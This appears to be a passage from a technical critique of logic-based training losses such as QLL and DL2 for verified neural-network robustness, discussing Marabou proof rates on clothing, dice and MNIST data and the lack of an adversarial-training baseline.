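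Even the 31.0% overstates how well DL2 did, because the property holds trivially for images of trousers and bags, which belong to neither group and make up a fifth of Fashion-MNIST. All five ordinary networks scored exactly 19.0%, which would happen if Marabou had checked the same sample for each network, 19% of it trousers and bags, and proved the property for no other images. If so, the proved share of the remaining images would be about 15% for DL2 and 84% for QLL.

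In the clothing results, QLL's softest setting, $p=1$, did best, with 97.4% proved, compared with 88.0% at $p=10$. This does not support Flinkow and colleagues' suggestion that QLL benefits because its "and" approaches the exact maximum as $p$ grows.

On the dice, no logic got past 15% for "exactly one", whereas STL and QLL both did well on "not both". A network can satisfy "not both" by predicting neither face when it is uncertain, but "exactly one" removes this option. For "not both", networks trained with Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic had the same accuracy and proof results as the ordinary networks, to the last digit, so their logical losses evidently had no effect on training.

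The dice results also come from a very small dataset, with 272 training images and 68 test images. In talk slides, Flinkow (2026) reports proved rates of 100% for the team's logic and 51.5% for DL2 on "not both" at 4/255. The paper's best QLL setting averaged 82.9%. Each percentage on the slides matches a whole number of the 68 test images, so these figures may come from a single run.

### The missing adversarial-training baseline

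The baseline in the 2026 experiments is ordinary training, with neither a logical loss nor adversarial training. The results therefore show that QLL outperforms other logics, but do not show whether any logic outperforms plain PGD training. This matters most for classification robustness, where QLL's loss is the cross-entropy with rescaled scores. Adversarial training with the same search and gradient balance might achieve roughly the same 46.0%.

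The same control would be useful for the clothing and dice properties. If the correct class of a clothing image keeps the highest score, it outscores every footwear class. The correct labels for a die also include exactly one face from each opposite pair. A network that adversarial training made correct throughout each region would therefore satisfy these properties without using their formulas. Logical training would be worthwhile if it satisfied them more often or with less loss of accuracy, which only a direct comparison can show. In Casadio and colleagues' earlier control run, most of DL2's apparent advantage in accuracy turned out to come from the weighting of the losses, so a comparison here could also change the conclusions.

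TRADES would be a natural control for limits on how far outputs move, and certified training would be one for the proved percentages. *PaRoT* (Ayers, Eiras and colleagues, 2020) used box bounds to train MNIST networks for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. For a network with two convolutional layers, it proved at least 87.2% of test images robust, with a test error of 2.0%. QLL's networks, trained for changes of 0.2, reached 88.2% (± 2.7) when Marabou checked them at 0.1. The networks and verification methods differ, so these figures do not rank the two approaches, but they show that training without a logic had reached a similar level six years earlier. With newer certified training, Melis and colleagues proved 93.98% even at 0.3, though they used a seven-layer network, while the QLL networks had only two small convolutional layers, with 4 and 8 channels.
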